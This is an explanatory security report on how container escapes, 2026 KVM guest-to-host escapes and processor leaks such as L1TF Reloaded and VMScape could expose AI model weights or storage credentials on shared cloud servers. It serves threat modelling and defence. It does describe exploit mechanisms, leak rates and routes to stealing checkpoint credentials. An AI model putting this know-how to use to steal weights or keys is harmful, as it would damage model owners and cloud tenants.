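Wiz's accounts mostly describe access to files and credentials rather than memory. An intruder who escapes from a container on such a service can read the machine's files and look for the passwords or keys that the machine uses to contact the service's control systems. With these, the intruder may reach other customers' code, data and secrets, including those on other machines.

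Credentials can be more useful than memory access to someone stealing a model. A key to the storage service may give access to the checkpoint file, which needs no reconstruction, and the thief doesn't need to share a machine with the victim. Reading the model from memory is more attractive if the owner has encrypted the file.

All of this evidence comes from researchers testing defences, so it shows what attackers could have done but not whether anyone did. Wiz withheld the technical details of the 2024 flaw until NVIDIA and the cloud providers had time to respond. Updating the toolkit fixes a particular flaw, but customers still share a kernel, so Wiz advises providers to assume containers will fail and add at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells security products and benefits from such warnings, but AWS takes the same position on containers even though it would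 have reason to play the warnings down.

### If each tenant has a separate virtual machine

Many cloud services already follow that advice, and for them a container escape is much less serious. AWS says in its bulletin on the runc flaws of November 2025, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate customers. It concludes that the flaws did not put its customers at risk from one another.

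In this arrangement, a container escape reaches only the tenant's own guest VM. The intruder gets root there, but a hostile customer who escapes their own container gains nothing that belongs to anyone else. To reach a neighbour, they would also need a VM escape or a way to read host memory from a guest. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a way to read host memory that was found in the live sandboxes of the hosting company Vercel.

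The same reasoning probably applies to Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. AWS had to fix the kernels that its customers' containers run on, but if each kernel runs in its own guest, a tenant who takes one over is still confined to that guest.

However, a separate guest doesn't protect a model from other containers in the same guest. The model's owner may run a monitoring tool or a data-processing program from a public container image beside the model server. If that image is malicious and exploits one of these flaws, it gets root in the guest and can copy the weights. Wiz therefore recommends that operators prioritize patching machines that run images from untrusted sources.

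Several customers' containers may also share one guest. Suppose a small hosting company rents a guest with eight GPUs from AWS and runs a different customer's container on each GPU. AWS's hypervisor separates the hosting company from AWS's other customers, but the hosting company's eight customers share one guest and one kernel. An escape from any of their containers can expose the models on all eight GPUs. AWS's statement that there is no risk between customers doesn't cover these eight customers. The same bulletin urges customers to install the updates if they use containers to isolate workloads within their own environments. Someone choosing a hosting service therefore learns little from knowing that it runs on a large cloud, and would need to ask whether other customers' containers run in the same guest.

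Some services isolate containers with gVisor, Google software that places a layer between a container's programs and the shared kernel so that fewer of the programs' calls reach the kernel directly. Wiz calls gVisor the de facto standard for isolating containers, but the 2024 toolkit flaw affected it too. The toolkit's helper works outside gVisor's layer and could still make the machine's files available inside the container. Wiz's method of using that access to take full control did not work unchanged on some Linux distributions, so gVisor made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

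Giving every customer a separate guest costs more when the models are small, because each guest needs its own GPU, or a share that the hardware or NVIDIA's virtualisation software sets aside for it, and a model of a few billion parameters may leave much of that idle. Providers can use more of each GPU by running many customers' containers on one kernel, so smaller models are the most likely to run beside other customers' containers. For a model that fills a whole server, the risk comes mostly from the owner's own containers.

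## How do software flaws let a virtual machine reach its host?

Giving each customer a separate virtual machine stops a container escape from reaching other customers, as long as the hypervisor isolates the virtual machines from each other. But the hypervisor and the host kernel process input from every virtual machine, so a hostile tenant may be able to exploit bugs in either one.

Between June and October 2026, researchers published four such flaws, called ITScape, Januscape, Zapscape and PwnEscape. All four are in the Linux kernel and affect hosts that run KVM.

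### What a guest can influence on its host

A guest virtual machine depends on host code for memory, devices, network connections and disks. A hostile tenant can use each of these to send chosen values to that code, which runs with more privileges than the guest.

The host assigns physical memory when a guest starts to use it, can take that memory back later, and updates the second set of page tables each time. The guest's behaviour determines when these steps happen and in what order. If the guest runs its own hypervisor, the host must also process page tables that the guest wrote.

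When a driver in the guest writes to the control register of an imitated device, host code works out how the real device would respond. QEMU is an open-source program that does this, and Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes it as the basis of most Linux virtualisation. KVM imitates some devices inside the host kernel instead, because this is faster. Many guests also use virtio devices, which don't copy any real hardware. The guest places requests in memory shared with the host, and host code has to check each request's addresses and lengths.

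Network packets from a guest often pass through the host kernel's ordinary network code. That code is large and old, and it handles traffic from the host's own programs as well as from tenants.

Disk images are a risk when tenants can upload their own, because host software must interpret a file the tenant made. Some image formats let an image take part of its contents from another file. Host software that follows such a reference without checking it could open one of the host's files for the tenant, perhaps a model's checkpoint. None of the four flaws of 2026 involves disk images.

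The security firm STAR Labs won the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in 2025 with an escape from a major hypervisor. When choosing a target before the contest, it considered imitated devices, the host side of virtio, and nested virtualisation (running a hypervisor inside a guest), according to its *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025). It chose imitated devices because they take in the most attacker-controlled input relative to the amount of code. By the end of 2026, researchers had published KVM escapes in or near all three areas.

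What an attacker gains depends on where the faulty code runs. QEMU runs as an ordinary process on the host, usually with a separate process for each guest. Exploiting a flaw in QEMU gives the attacker that process's rights, and the only guest memory in the process is the attacker's own. To reach another guest, the attacker needs a second flaw or a QEMU process that has more rights than necessary. A flaw in the host kernel can give the attacker control of the whole machine directly.

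### ITScape

Arm processors have an Interrupt Translation Service, which delivers signals from devices to the right processor core. KVM emulates this service inside the host kernel. Hyunwoo Kim's *ITScape* describes CVE-2026-46316, a flaw in the emulation that is triggered when two operations happen at almost the same moment.

The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using a record and frees the record's memory when the count reaches zero. ITScape could make KVM lower the count twice for the same user. The kernel then freed memory that was still in use, and an attacker who controlled what went there next could run code with the kernel's privileges. The fix, which AWS's *ALAS2023-2026-1894* (2026) lists for Amazon Linux, makes KVM lower the count only for the entry it has erased.

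The flaw entered the kernel in April 2024, and developers fixed it on 5 June 2026. It affects only hosts with Arm processors. Most AI servers use Intel or AMD processors, but NVIDIA sells GPUs paired with its own Arm-based processor, Grace.

An attacker needs root in the guest, which customers who rent a virtual machine normally have. A tenant with only a container in someone else's guest would first need another flaw to become root there. Kim names Dirty Frag, one of the kernel flaws of spring 2026, as an example. With both flaws, a tenant could get from the container through the virtual machine to the host.

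Kim's public demonstration makes the host kernel create a file as root. It ran on an emulated Arm machine, and a test program from the Linux source code set up part of the attack from the host's side. A real tenant would have to do that part from inside the guest. Kim says a complete version exists but has not released it, so outsiders cannot check how reliably it works on a cloud server.

### Januscape and Zapscape

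Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) and Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) affect Intel and AMD hosts that let guests run their own hypervisors, a feature called nested virtualisation. Software developers use it for testing, and hosting companies use it to divide a rented guest into smaller ones.

Processors have built-in support for two address translations, but a program in a nested guest needs three. The first converts the program's virtual address to an address in the nested guest, the second converts that to an address in the outer guest, and the third converts that to an address in the host's memory. KVM combines the last two translations into shadow page tables, which the processor uses. KVM's shadow MMU (memory management unit) code maintains these tables.

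This code is older than the processors' support for the second translation. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains that most servers no longer use the code, but nested virtualisation brings it back into use. He says the Januscape flaw had remained there since 2010 because few people reviewed an optional feature.

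An error in the shadow MMU is especially serious because its tables determine which host memory a nested guest can reach. Januscape is a "use-after-free" error, in which the kernel keeps using memory after releasing it, when that memory may already contain something else. According to SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*, an attacker could potentially run code on the host.

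Kernel developers fixed Januscape on 4 July 2026, according to PrivateDevOps' *Januscape CVE-2026-53359 KVM guest-to-host escape*, and the flaw became public two days later. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* (2026) says that it affects all Ubuntu releases and that the published demonstration crashes the host from inside a guest. A crash stops every guest on the server but doesn't reveal any model weights.

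The reward for Januscape suggests that it can do more than cause a crash. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google, which runs a contest for KVM escapes, paid Kim $250,000. Google is unlikely to have paid that much for a crash alone. However, the code for a full takeover isn't public.

Zapscape has a different cause in the same part of the kernel. To save memory, KVM sometimes removes a shadow table and the tables beneath it. During this clean-up, it could free a table still in use. According to Kim's *Zapscape*, the error existed from July 2020 until developers fixed it on 21 July 2026. On Intel processors, Zapscape also requires the host to offer guests two particular page-table formats, so it affects fewer Intel hosts than Januscape does.

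The Zapscape demonstration goes further than the public one for Januscape because it runs code as root on the host, which was an emulated AMD machine. Kim says an attacker would have to adapt the code to the kernel of a real cloud server, but considers this easy.

Operators who can't install the fixes can turn off nested virtualisation. VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*, written for hosting companies that use its management software, says this removes the main route of attack. It adds that current kernels turn the feature on by default, so operators may be exposed without having chosen to offer it. Google dealt with the problem centrally, and customers with managed virtual machines need to do nothing, according to Google Cloud's *GCP-2026-052* (2026). That notice, dated 7 August, covers a flaw in the shadow MMU that is probably Zapscape, given the date.

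A hosting company that serves several customers from one rented guest needs nested virtualisation to follow Wiz's advice and put each customer in a separate virtual machine. This separates its customers better, but the large provider underneath has to expose the shadow MMU to the company's guest. The company could instead rent a whole server, but it would then be responsible for the host kernel.

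### PwnEscape

The hosting company Vercel's Sandbox service runs untrusted code in small virtual machines on bare-metal servers rented from AWS. It uses KVM and Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program that creates the virtual machines. In August 2026, Vercel offered up to $1 million in total for breaking out of them. It paid only for live demonstrations, not for findings from code analysis alone (Vercel, 2026). Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai received the highest single reward, $50,000, for PwnEscape.

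The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, is in the host kernel's network code, not in Firecracker or KVM. Packets carry a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can let the host compute the checksum and attach instructions about where to write it. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the kernel didn't check these instructions well enough. A guest could make the kernel write the checksum over the packet's header, which contains addresses and lengths, after the kernel had checked that header.

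In Yibelo's demonstration, the packet was 28 bytes long, including a 20-byte header. The misplaced checksum changed the header's stated length to 60 bytes. The kernel still relied on its earlier check, so it copied 60 bytes and sent them back to the guest. The last 32 bytes came from whatever was next to the packet in the host's memory. In 2024, NVIDIA's container toolkit had a similar gap between check and use.

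#### What the researchers did on Vercel's servers and in the laboratory

Vercel has confirmed that the researchers leaked host memory on its production service, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. Each packet leaked about 32 bytes, Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, citing Vercel. The researchers gained root only on their own laboratory machines.

In the laboratory, the researchers could also write selected 64-byte pieces of the host kernel's memory. iTnews, an Australian technology news site, reports that they used their access to find the Firecracker process and make it run a function of their choice. The function ran as root because Firecracker did. It only printed a message as proof, and the guest kept working.

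Operators are supposed to start Firecracker through a wrapper called the jailer, which takes away most of its privileges. Yibelo's team ran it without the jailer, so their demonstration doesn't show whether the jailer would have stopped the attack. With the jailer, the same attack would have given control of a process with few privileges. That might not have stopped a determined attacker, because the kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions and the attacker could already write to some of the kernel's memory.

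The first reports described a complete compromise. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) cites the bounty notice, which describes an escape to the "EC2 host" that lets an attacker read and change other tenants' data and run code in their guests. Control of the host would allow all of this, and the notice's wording resembles the goals of the challenge, which ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* lists as reaching an EC2 host, or reaching or crashing another tenant's sandbox. The notice is therefore best read as describing what the flaw could allow. No later account reports that the researchers read a particular customer's data or took over a Vercel server.

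"EC2 host" is also misleading because Vercel, not AWS, runs the host's kernel. Vercel rents the whole machine from EC2, AWS's server rental service, so the tenants at risk were Vercel's customers. In a bulletin of 15 October, quoted by iTnews, AWS said that EC2, Lambda (its service for running customers' programs) and Fargate were not affected and that customers of these services did not need to act. EC2 was probably unaffected partly because AWS's Nitro System handles guests' network traffic on separate cards. Companies that run their own KVM hosts, including on rented bare-metal machines, have to fix the kernel themselves.

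#### Age and correction

Gerke traces the error to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. AWS lists kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected, but that range probably reflects the versions it supports rather than the flaw's full history.

The fix stops the kernel from writing a checksum into the header. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* says the fix adds this check at five places in the network code. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, calls it an additional safeguard, and a fuller check of the instructions that arrive with packets is still to come. The researchers believe PwnEscape belongs to a new class of flaws, in which such instructions alter packets that the kernel has already checked. If they are right, the network code may contain more flaws of this kind.

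Developers accepted the fix on 8 October and merged it into the main kernel on 14 October, but a server gets it only when the operator installs a new kernel and restarts. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox soon had fixed versions. At the end of October, SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs, and Red Hat had fixed only some products. Clubic reports that the German hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers, while its competitor Hetzner installed a temporary filter. A customer with a virtual machine can only ask the provider about the flaw.

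The Linux kernel team rates PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rate it 8.8. The lower score assumes the attacker needs some privileges in the guest. The difference is irrelevant for the guest's tenant, but it could matter for an intruder who has broken into only one program in the guest.

| Flaw | Faulty host code | What the attacker needs | In the kernel since | Publicly demonstrated | Fixed in 2026 |
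|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | Imitated interrupt service | Arm host, root in the guest | 2024 | Kernel code on an emulated host, with help from the host's side | 5 June |
| Januscape | Shadow MMU | Intel or AMD host, nested virtualisation | 2010 | Crash of the host | 4 July |
| Zapscape | Shadow MMU | AMD host or some Intel hosts, nested virtualisation, root in the guest | 2020 | Code as root on an emulated host | 21 July |
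| PwnEscape | Network code | Guest traffic that passes through the host's kernel | 2008 | Memory leak in production, code as root in the laboratory | 8 October |

### How much of a model these flaws could expose

The leak on Vercel's servers was a poor way to steal a model. At 32 bytes per packet, leaking 140 GB would take about 4.4 billion packets, or 12 hours at 100,000 packets a second. Even then, the attacker would probably not have the model, because the leaked bytes come from memory next to the packet, where the host kernel mostly keeps its own data and remnants of other traffic. Another guest's weights are in separate memory pages. While a neighbour's server downloads a checkpoint, fragments of it might pass through the network code, but they would usually be encrypted.

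Small leaks can be more damaging if they contain a password or key, which may be no longer than 32 bytes. Small leaks can also help with a larger attack. Kernels place their data at random addresses to make attacks harder, and the laboratory attack used leaked memory to find that data.

An attacker who controls the host kernel can copy the whole model, as the provider's administrator could. This mainly threatens models that run on one or a few GPUs, because they are more likely to share a server with other tenants than models that fill one. The threat applies especially at smaller companies that run KVM on their own machines. Credentials found on the host might also give access to other servers, as with Wiz's container escapes.

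Neither Clubic nor Cybernews knew of any confirmed malicious use of PwnEscape. An attacker who used it quietly before October would have been hard to notice, because the victim's own logs would contain no record of the attack.

### AI models and the search for such flaws

Researchers found PwnEscape in three days using a system called Omega-Pwn, which relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its reasoning. They put the cost of using the model at under $700. That figure excludes the largest expense, the time of the people who directed the search, checked the model's hypotheses and confirmed the results. These people already understood kernels and virtual machines, and the result suggests that people with such expertise can now search far more code than before.

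Rediscovering a flaw is even easier. Cybernews reports that Adel Ka, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, saw a screenshot of the bounty for PwnEscape and rediscovered the flaw with an AI assistant in under two hours. The assistant needed only the word "VirtIO" as a hint. Yibelo replied that the task had become much easier once developers discussed the flaw on public mailing lists.

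In the bulletin *CVE-2026-5747* (7 April 2026), AWS thanks the AI developer Anthropic for reporting an error in the virtualisation software Firecracker. A guest with root could change a virtio device's settings after the device had started, when they should have been locked, and Firecracker might then write outside the intended memory. This could crash Firecracker or potentially run code on the host, although running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or a particular snapshot configuration.

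The flaw is in Firecracker's optional, faster method of connecting devices. The default method is unaffected, and AWS says the flaw did not affect any of its services. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a severity of 8.7 under the current version of CVSS and 7.5 under the previous one. AWS credits Anthropic but doesn't say whether an AI model found the flaw, so the case is weaker evidence of AI's abilities than PwnEscape.

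In 2026, the security company Calif also found an escape from QEMU by pairing AI models with human experts. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a kernel flaw from the same year that an AI system from the security company XBOW found and developed into an attack largely by itself. The flaw allowed a write of only 16 bytes, which human reviewers might have dismissed as harmless, but XBOW's system used it to gain root. The attack isn't a VM escape, and it requires control over the machine's network settings.

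The same article cites 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That figure overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security. Most of these flaws would not help a guest reach its host. Januscape and PwnEscape, which went unnoticed for 16 and 18 years, are better evidence that serious errors remain in the code. Krell expects AI-assisted analysis to uncover more errors this old over the following 12 to 18 months.

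Defenders benefit when the finder reports the flaw, as in all these cases. Rewards affect how often finders do so. An engineer quoted by Cybernews claimed, without evidence, that PwnEscape would have sold for $1 million on the black market. Vercel's chief technology officer proposed a shared fund for flaws that affect the whole industry.

A flaw remains dangerous for a time after it is reported. Ka needed less than two hours to rediscover PwnEscape, while some Linux distributions still had no complete fix more than two weeks after the correction became public. For a model on a shared server, how quickly the provider restarts its hosts may therefore matter as much as which hypervisor it chooses.

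## How much of another customer's memory can processor flaws leak?

PwnEscape and the other flaws of 2026 are software mistakes, so a corrected kernel removes them. Some flaws are in the processor itself and can let a guest learn the contents of memory that the page tables block it from accessing. Researchers call attacks on these flaws transient execution attacks because they recover data from traces left by instructions that the processor ran speculatively and then discarded. In tests published so far, the leaks are far too slow to copy a large model but fast enough to copy a key.

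### How discarded instructions leave traces

A processor can run instructions much faster than main memory can deliver data. To avoid waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and starts on those instructions early. This is called speculative execution. The processor keeps the results if the prediction was right. Otherwise it discards them, and the program continues as though the extra instructions had never run.

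However, whatever the discarded instructions loaded stays in the core's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Programs cannot list the cache's contents, but they can time their own reads. A read from the cache is noticeably faster than one from main memory, so the timing shows which data were already cached.

Spectre, which became public in January 2018, turns this into a way of reading secrets. Suppose the host's code keeps a list of 100 items and lets a guest ask for one by number. The code checks that the number is in range before it reads the item. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will succeed again. The guest then sends a much larger number, and while the check is still pending, the processor reads a byte from beyond the end of the list. If the next instruction uses that byte to choose one of 256 places to load from, the data at that place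 ends up in the cache. The check then fails and the processor discards the byte. But the guest can work out from timing which place the processor loaded, and so the byte's value.

In response to the guest's request, host code reads memory that the host is allowed to access but the guest is not. The guest learns the result through the cache without ever reading that memory itself, and the page tables work as designed throughout.

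### Meltdown, L1TF and the partial fixes

Unlike Spectre, which became public at the same time, Meltdown works without suitable code in the victim. On affected processors, an ordinary program could read kernel memory because the processor passed the data to later instructions before it acted on the failed permission check. Linux normally maps all of a machine's physical memory into the kernel's address space, so the program could read the data of every container on the machine.

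L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) is the most relevant of the early flaws for virtual machines. It affects Intel processors and undermines the second address translation, which normally confines a guest to its own memory. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, explains that a guest with root can mark an entry in its own page tables as invalid. Affected processors report an error when they meet such an entry, but before the error takes effect, they treat the address in the entry as a real location in the host's memory and skip the hypervisor's tables. If the core's first-level (L1) data cache holds the data at that location, the guest can recover it through timing.

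A guest using L1TF can read only what is in the L1 data cache, which holds a tiny part of a server's memory. Defenders therefore concentrated on keeping other customers' data out of the cache while an untrusted guest is running. Turning off the processor's support for the second address translation would stop L1TF completely, but it would slow guests down so much that providers chose two measures that slowed guests less.

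One measure empties the L1 data cache before a guest starts running. The other, core scheduling, is used because many cores run two threads at once and both threads share the cache. It assigns a core's two threads only to guests that trust each other, usually to the same guest. Together, the measures prevent one guest from reading another's data directly.

These defenses leave a gap, because the hypervisor can be working on one thread while the guest runs on the other. The hypervisor could close it by pausing the second thread each time, but that would be considerably slower. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit such a brief overlap, and the hypervisor rarely touches other customers' secrets.

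### L1TF Reloaded

Hertogh and colleagues, mostly at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, exploited that gap by combining L1TF with half of a Spectre attack. They call the combination L1TF Reloaded. Their paper is part of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

The full Spectre attack needs code that reads beyond the end of a list and then uses the result to choose another place to load from. Code with only the first step is very common, since it is just a list access with a range check. It seemed harmless on its own because it can bring a secret into the cache but does not reveal the secret's value. L1TF lets a guest read anything in the L1 data cache, but the guest cannot choose what the hypervisor puts there. By combining the two, a guest can make the hypervisor load a chosen piece of memory on one thread and use L1TF to read it on the other.

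Core scheduling even helped the attackers, because it made their two threads run on the same core at the same time, which the attack required.

Researchers had already described the idea for the Xen hypervisor in 2019, and one of them demonstrated it on Linux after adding a suitable piece of code himself. Google had tried to remove all such code from KVM, but Hertogh and colleagues found a usable piece within a few hours of reading. It was in the code that handles a guest's request to give up processor time.

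#### The tests on Google Cloud

The researchers told AWS and Google in advance which machines they would attack and when, and both companies gave permission. To protect other customers, the researchers rented whole servers and ran only their own guests on them. They otherwise worked like ordinary customers, with regular accounts and no inside information about the hypervisors, and had to work out the layout of the host kernel's data from what they leaked. Both providers confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software as the ones the researchers rented.

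The attacking guest was small, with two virtual processors and 7.5 GB of memory. Its target was another guest running the widely used web server Nginx in its default configuration. The goal was to find the private key the server uses to prove its identity to visitors. Anyone with this key can impersonate the site.

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the entire key, in 14.2 hours on average. The slowest stage was finding the hypervisor's list in the server's physical memory, which took 10.9 hours on average and anywhere from half an hour to three days. The three failed runs did not get past this stage. Finding the victim's guest took another 2.6 hours, finding the web server within the guest took about 20 minutes, and reading the key took 24 minutes.

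The attack leaked only about one byte per second, so reading all 7.5 GB of the victim's memory would have taken nearly 240 years. Instead, it followed the kernels' records from the host's list of running programs to the victim's page tables, and from there to the web server. Each step depended on reading addresses correctly, but on Google Cloud about half of the bytes were wrong at the chosen speed because of a defence that Google has not made public. The researchers therefore checked the result of each stage against what they expected to find and went back when it didn't match.

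Those servers were mostly idle, which might have made the attack unrealistically easy. The researchers repeated it with three more guests that put heavy loads on the cache, disk and network, while another machine contacted the web server 100 times a second. All ten runs succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

#### AWS, detection and repair

The same flaw let the researchers read the host kernel's memory on AWS with better accuracy, about 95 percent. They could see that two other guests were on the server but could not read data from either, because AWS removes guests' memory from the hypervisor's address space. Knowing the host's memory layout could still help with a different attack, such as a VM escape.

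Neither provider's monitoring detected the work, even though it lasted several months and Google had been watching for certain L1TF attacks since 2018. The lack of reported thefts by this method is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has used it.

Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid over $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug programme had given. The researchers wrote a fix for the code that the attack used, Linux developers adopted it, and AWS and Google installed it. Google also protected its affected servers with address space isolation, which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach most of the time. The published attack should therefore no longer work at either company. Other providers with affected processors may still be at risk if they haven't updated their kernels, and similar code may remain elsewhere in the hypervisor.

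### VMScape

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that works on newer processors but reaches less memory. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, a guest can leak any memory of the QEMU process on its host, at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor.

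VMScape uses a variant of Spectre that exploits how processors predict jumps. Programs often look up the address of a jump just before making it, and the processor predicts that address from earlier jumps. On affected processors, a guest's jumps can influence the predictions for QEMU, the program that emulates devices for the guest. The guest can therefore make the processor speculatively run the wrong parts of QEMU's code, then use the cache to recover the data those parts read.

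Linux already cleared these predictions when it switched between two guests or two processes. But KVM runs a guest and its QEMU as parts of the same process, so Linux did not clear them when switching from one to the other.

#### Whose memory the process holds

An attacker using VMScape can read only the QEMU process that serves their own guest. That process holds the guest's memory, the state of its emulated devices and possibly the key to its disk. Some accounts therefore overstate the danger to other customers. Wiz's *CVE-2025-40300* warns that a guest might learn hypervisor memory belonging to other guests, and Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* describes stolen encryption keys as a direct path to neighbours' data.

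The researchers leaked such a disk key. A tenant gains little from the key if it only unlocks a disk the tenant can already read. The leak would be more useful if the provider used the same key for several customers' disks, or if the process also held a password for a shared storage system. Both would be poor practice by the provider.

Processor flaws also pose a more direct risk within a single guest. QEMU can read all of the guest's memory, so an ordinary program in the guest, without root access, might exploit QEMU to reach data that the guest's kernel denies it. *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns of attacks on the guest's kernel by this route. This could affect a small hosting company that runs several customers' containers in one rented guest, or a model owner who runs an untrusted program beside the model server.

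The whole attack took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. SC Media reports 98.7 percent accuracy for the leaked bytes but a success rate of only 43 percent. An attacker may need several attempts, but this is little obstacle because each takes only minutes.

#### Affected processors and the cost of the fix

The ETH researchers found weaknesses in all five generations of AMD's Zen processors and in Intel's Coffee Lake, which dates from 2017. Kaspersky concludes that the attack is not possible on newer Intel designs, but the kernel documentation gives a longer list of processors that need a fix, including Intel's Skylake, some Cascade Lake processors, and Alder Lake and newer. The two accounts differ because, according to SecurityWeek, newer Intel processors separate the predictions of host and guest better but still have gaps that might allow a related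 attack. The researchers did not demonstrate a full attack on every processor in the kernel documentation's list.

Linux now records when a core has run a guest and clears that core's branch predictions before QEMU next runs on it. The kernel skips this step if QEMU isn't needed, so the slowdown depends on how often a guest needs QEMU. Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300* says workloads that switch to QEMU frequently slow down the most.

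Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, measured how the fix affected network throughput between guest and host on a recent Intel server processor. In the worst case, where QEMU handled the network traffic itself, throughput fell by 12.5 percent. Many of the other tests showed losses of a few percent or none. Gupta, who works at Intel, proposed a lighter method for newer Intel processors that clears only the history of recent jumps, which reduced the largest loss to 3.8 percent. A language model does most of its arithmetic on the GPU and sends little text over the network, so a provider has little reason to leave the fix out.

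### Why the weights are too large

Llama 3 70B has 140 GB of weights. Leaking them would take about 4,400 years at one byte per second, or about 139 years at VMScape's 32 bytes per second. The table compares the time needed to leak models and much shorter secrets if the attacker has already found the data and reads every byte correctly the first time.

| Target | Size | At 1 byte per second | At 32 bytes per second |
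|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 32 seconds | 1 second |
| 2,048-bit web server key | 256 bytes | 4 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1.8 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 3.6 GB | 114 years | 3.6 years |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 35 GB | 1,100 years | 35 years |
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 140 GB | 4,400 years | 139 years |
| A trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 2,000 GB | 63,000 years | 2,000 years |

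Even the smallest model in the table would probably be out of date before the faster attack finished reading it. An attacker would need to read about 54,000 bytes per second to steal 140 GB within a month, roughly 1,700 times VMScape's rate.

Errors make the figures worse. If 5 percent of bytes are wrong, as in the tests on AWS, nearly a tenth of all 16-bit weights contain an error. At the 50 percent error rate on Google Cloud, three quarters do. A wrong byte can change a weight from a small fraction to an enormous number, so such a copy would be useless. The attacker could read each byte several times and compare the results, but that would take several times as long. A web server's key is easier to steal because it consists of two prime numbers, and an incorrect reading is almost never prime. Hertogh and colleagues used this to check the numbers they had leaked, but there is no such test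 for ordinary weights.

An attacker could try to leak from many cores at once. The servers in the Google Cloud tests had 96 virtual processors, or 48 cores with two threads each. If the attacker rented 47 of those cores and leaked a byte per second from each, 140 GB would still take over 90 years. If the owner ran the same model on a thousand such servers and the attacker rented nearly all the space beside every copy, the time would fall to about five weeks. This is possible in theory, but the attacker would need tens of thousands of rented guests, all in the right places, and would have to escape the notice of both the provider and the owner.

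A better attack is a more serious possibility. The rate of one byte per second comes from one particular attack, not a hardware limit. Hertogh and colleagues could use the code they relied on only about 0.1 percent of the time, because of an earlier check in the same function. If someone found similar code without this restriction, and the rest of the attack could keep up, the rate might rise as much as a thousandfold. Reading the 140 GB would then take about four and a half years, which is still too long for most thieves, but reading the 1.8-billion-parameter model would take only about six weeks.

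The location of the weights is another obstacle. Both attacks recover data that the processor loads from main memory into its cache, but a model in service is usually in GPU memory, which the processor rarely reads. The attacker would mostly have to rely on the copy of the weights in the page cache, which the operating system may discard at any time during the years the leak would take. Models that run on the processor alone lack this protection, but they are usually small.

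### Keys and credentials

An attacker who can leak the credential for downloading a model's weights doesn't need to leak the weights themselves. When a model server starts, it often fetches its checkpoint from a storage service and identifies itself with a credential, such as an access key or a temporary token. Credentials range from a few dozen to perhaps a couple of thousand characters. Even at one byte per second, reading one takes from under a minute to about half an hour, plus the hours of preparation.

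Neither research team tried to steal a storage credential, but such a credential and the web server key in the Google Cloud tests are both short secrets in another guest's main memory, and the processor handles them the same way. They differ mainly in how easy they are to find. Nginx keeps its key in a predictable place, and its code is public. A thief could also study vLLM or another open-source model server on their own machine, but would have to guess more with a developer's private software.

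To use the credential, the thief needs the name of the storage location, which is probably in the same guest's memory. The credential must also include permission to read the checkpoint. If the owner has limited it to requests from their own network, the thief also needs access to a machine on that network.

Temporary credentials offer only limited protection. Nearly all of the 14-hour attack went into locating the hypervisor's list and then the victim, and reading the key took less than half an hour. A thief who has found the right place can therefore wait for the next token and read it before it expires, even if tokens last only an hour. Shorter lifetimes and longer tokens make this harder, especially when many bytes are read incorrectly.

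If the owner encrypted the checkpoint separately, the thief also needs the decryption key, which is often only 32 bytes long. The key has to be in the guest's memory while the model server decrypts the file, but the server can erase it afterwards. The thief would then have to read the key during decryption, perhaps during a restart. An owner can therefore make this attack much harder by keeping keys and credentials in memory only for the minutes when the server needs them.

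A thief who had a web server's private key and could redirect users' traffic could impersonate the service and collect users' questions, but would not get the model. An administrator's password or login key could be more useful, because someone who can log in as root can copy the weights from memory or disk at full speed.

Using a stolen credential is also riskier for the attacker than leaking it. Neither provider's monitoring detected the leak, but a 140 GB download passes through the storage service, which can record who requested the file and from where. An alert for downloads from unfamiliar machines may be the owner's best chance of noticing the theft.

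### Are these attacks practical?

Many security specialists have regarded transient execution attacks as impractical. VUSec, the Amsterdam group behind Rain, lists the usual reasons: the attacker needs expert knowledge of processors and must share one with the victim, and the leaks are slow and unreliable. Kaspersky considers a real-world VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely because a patch exists and some servers encrypt guests' memory.

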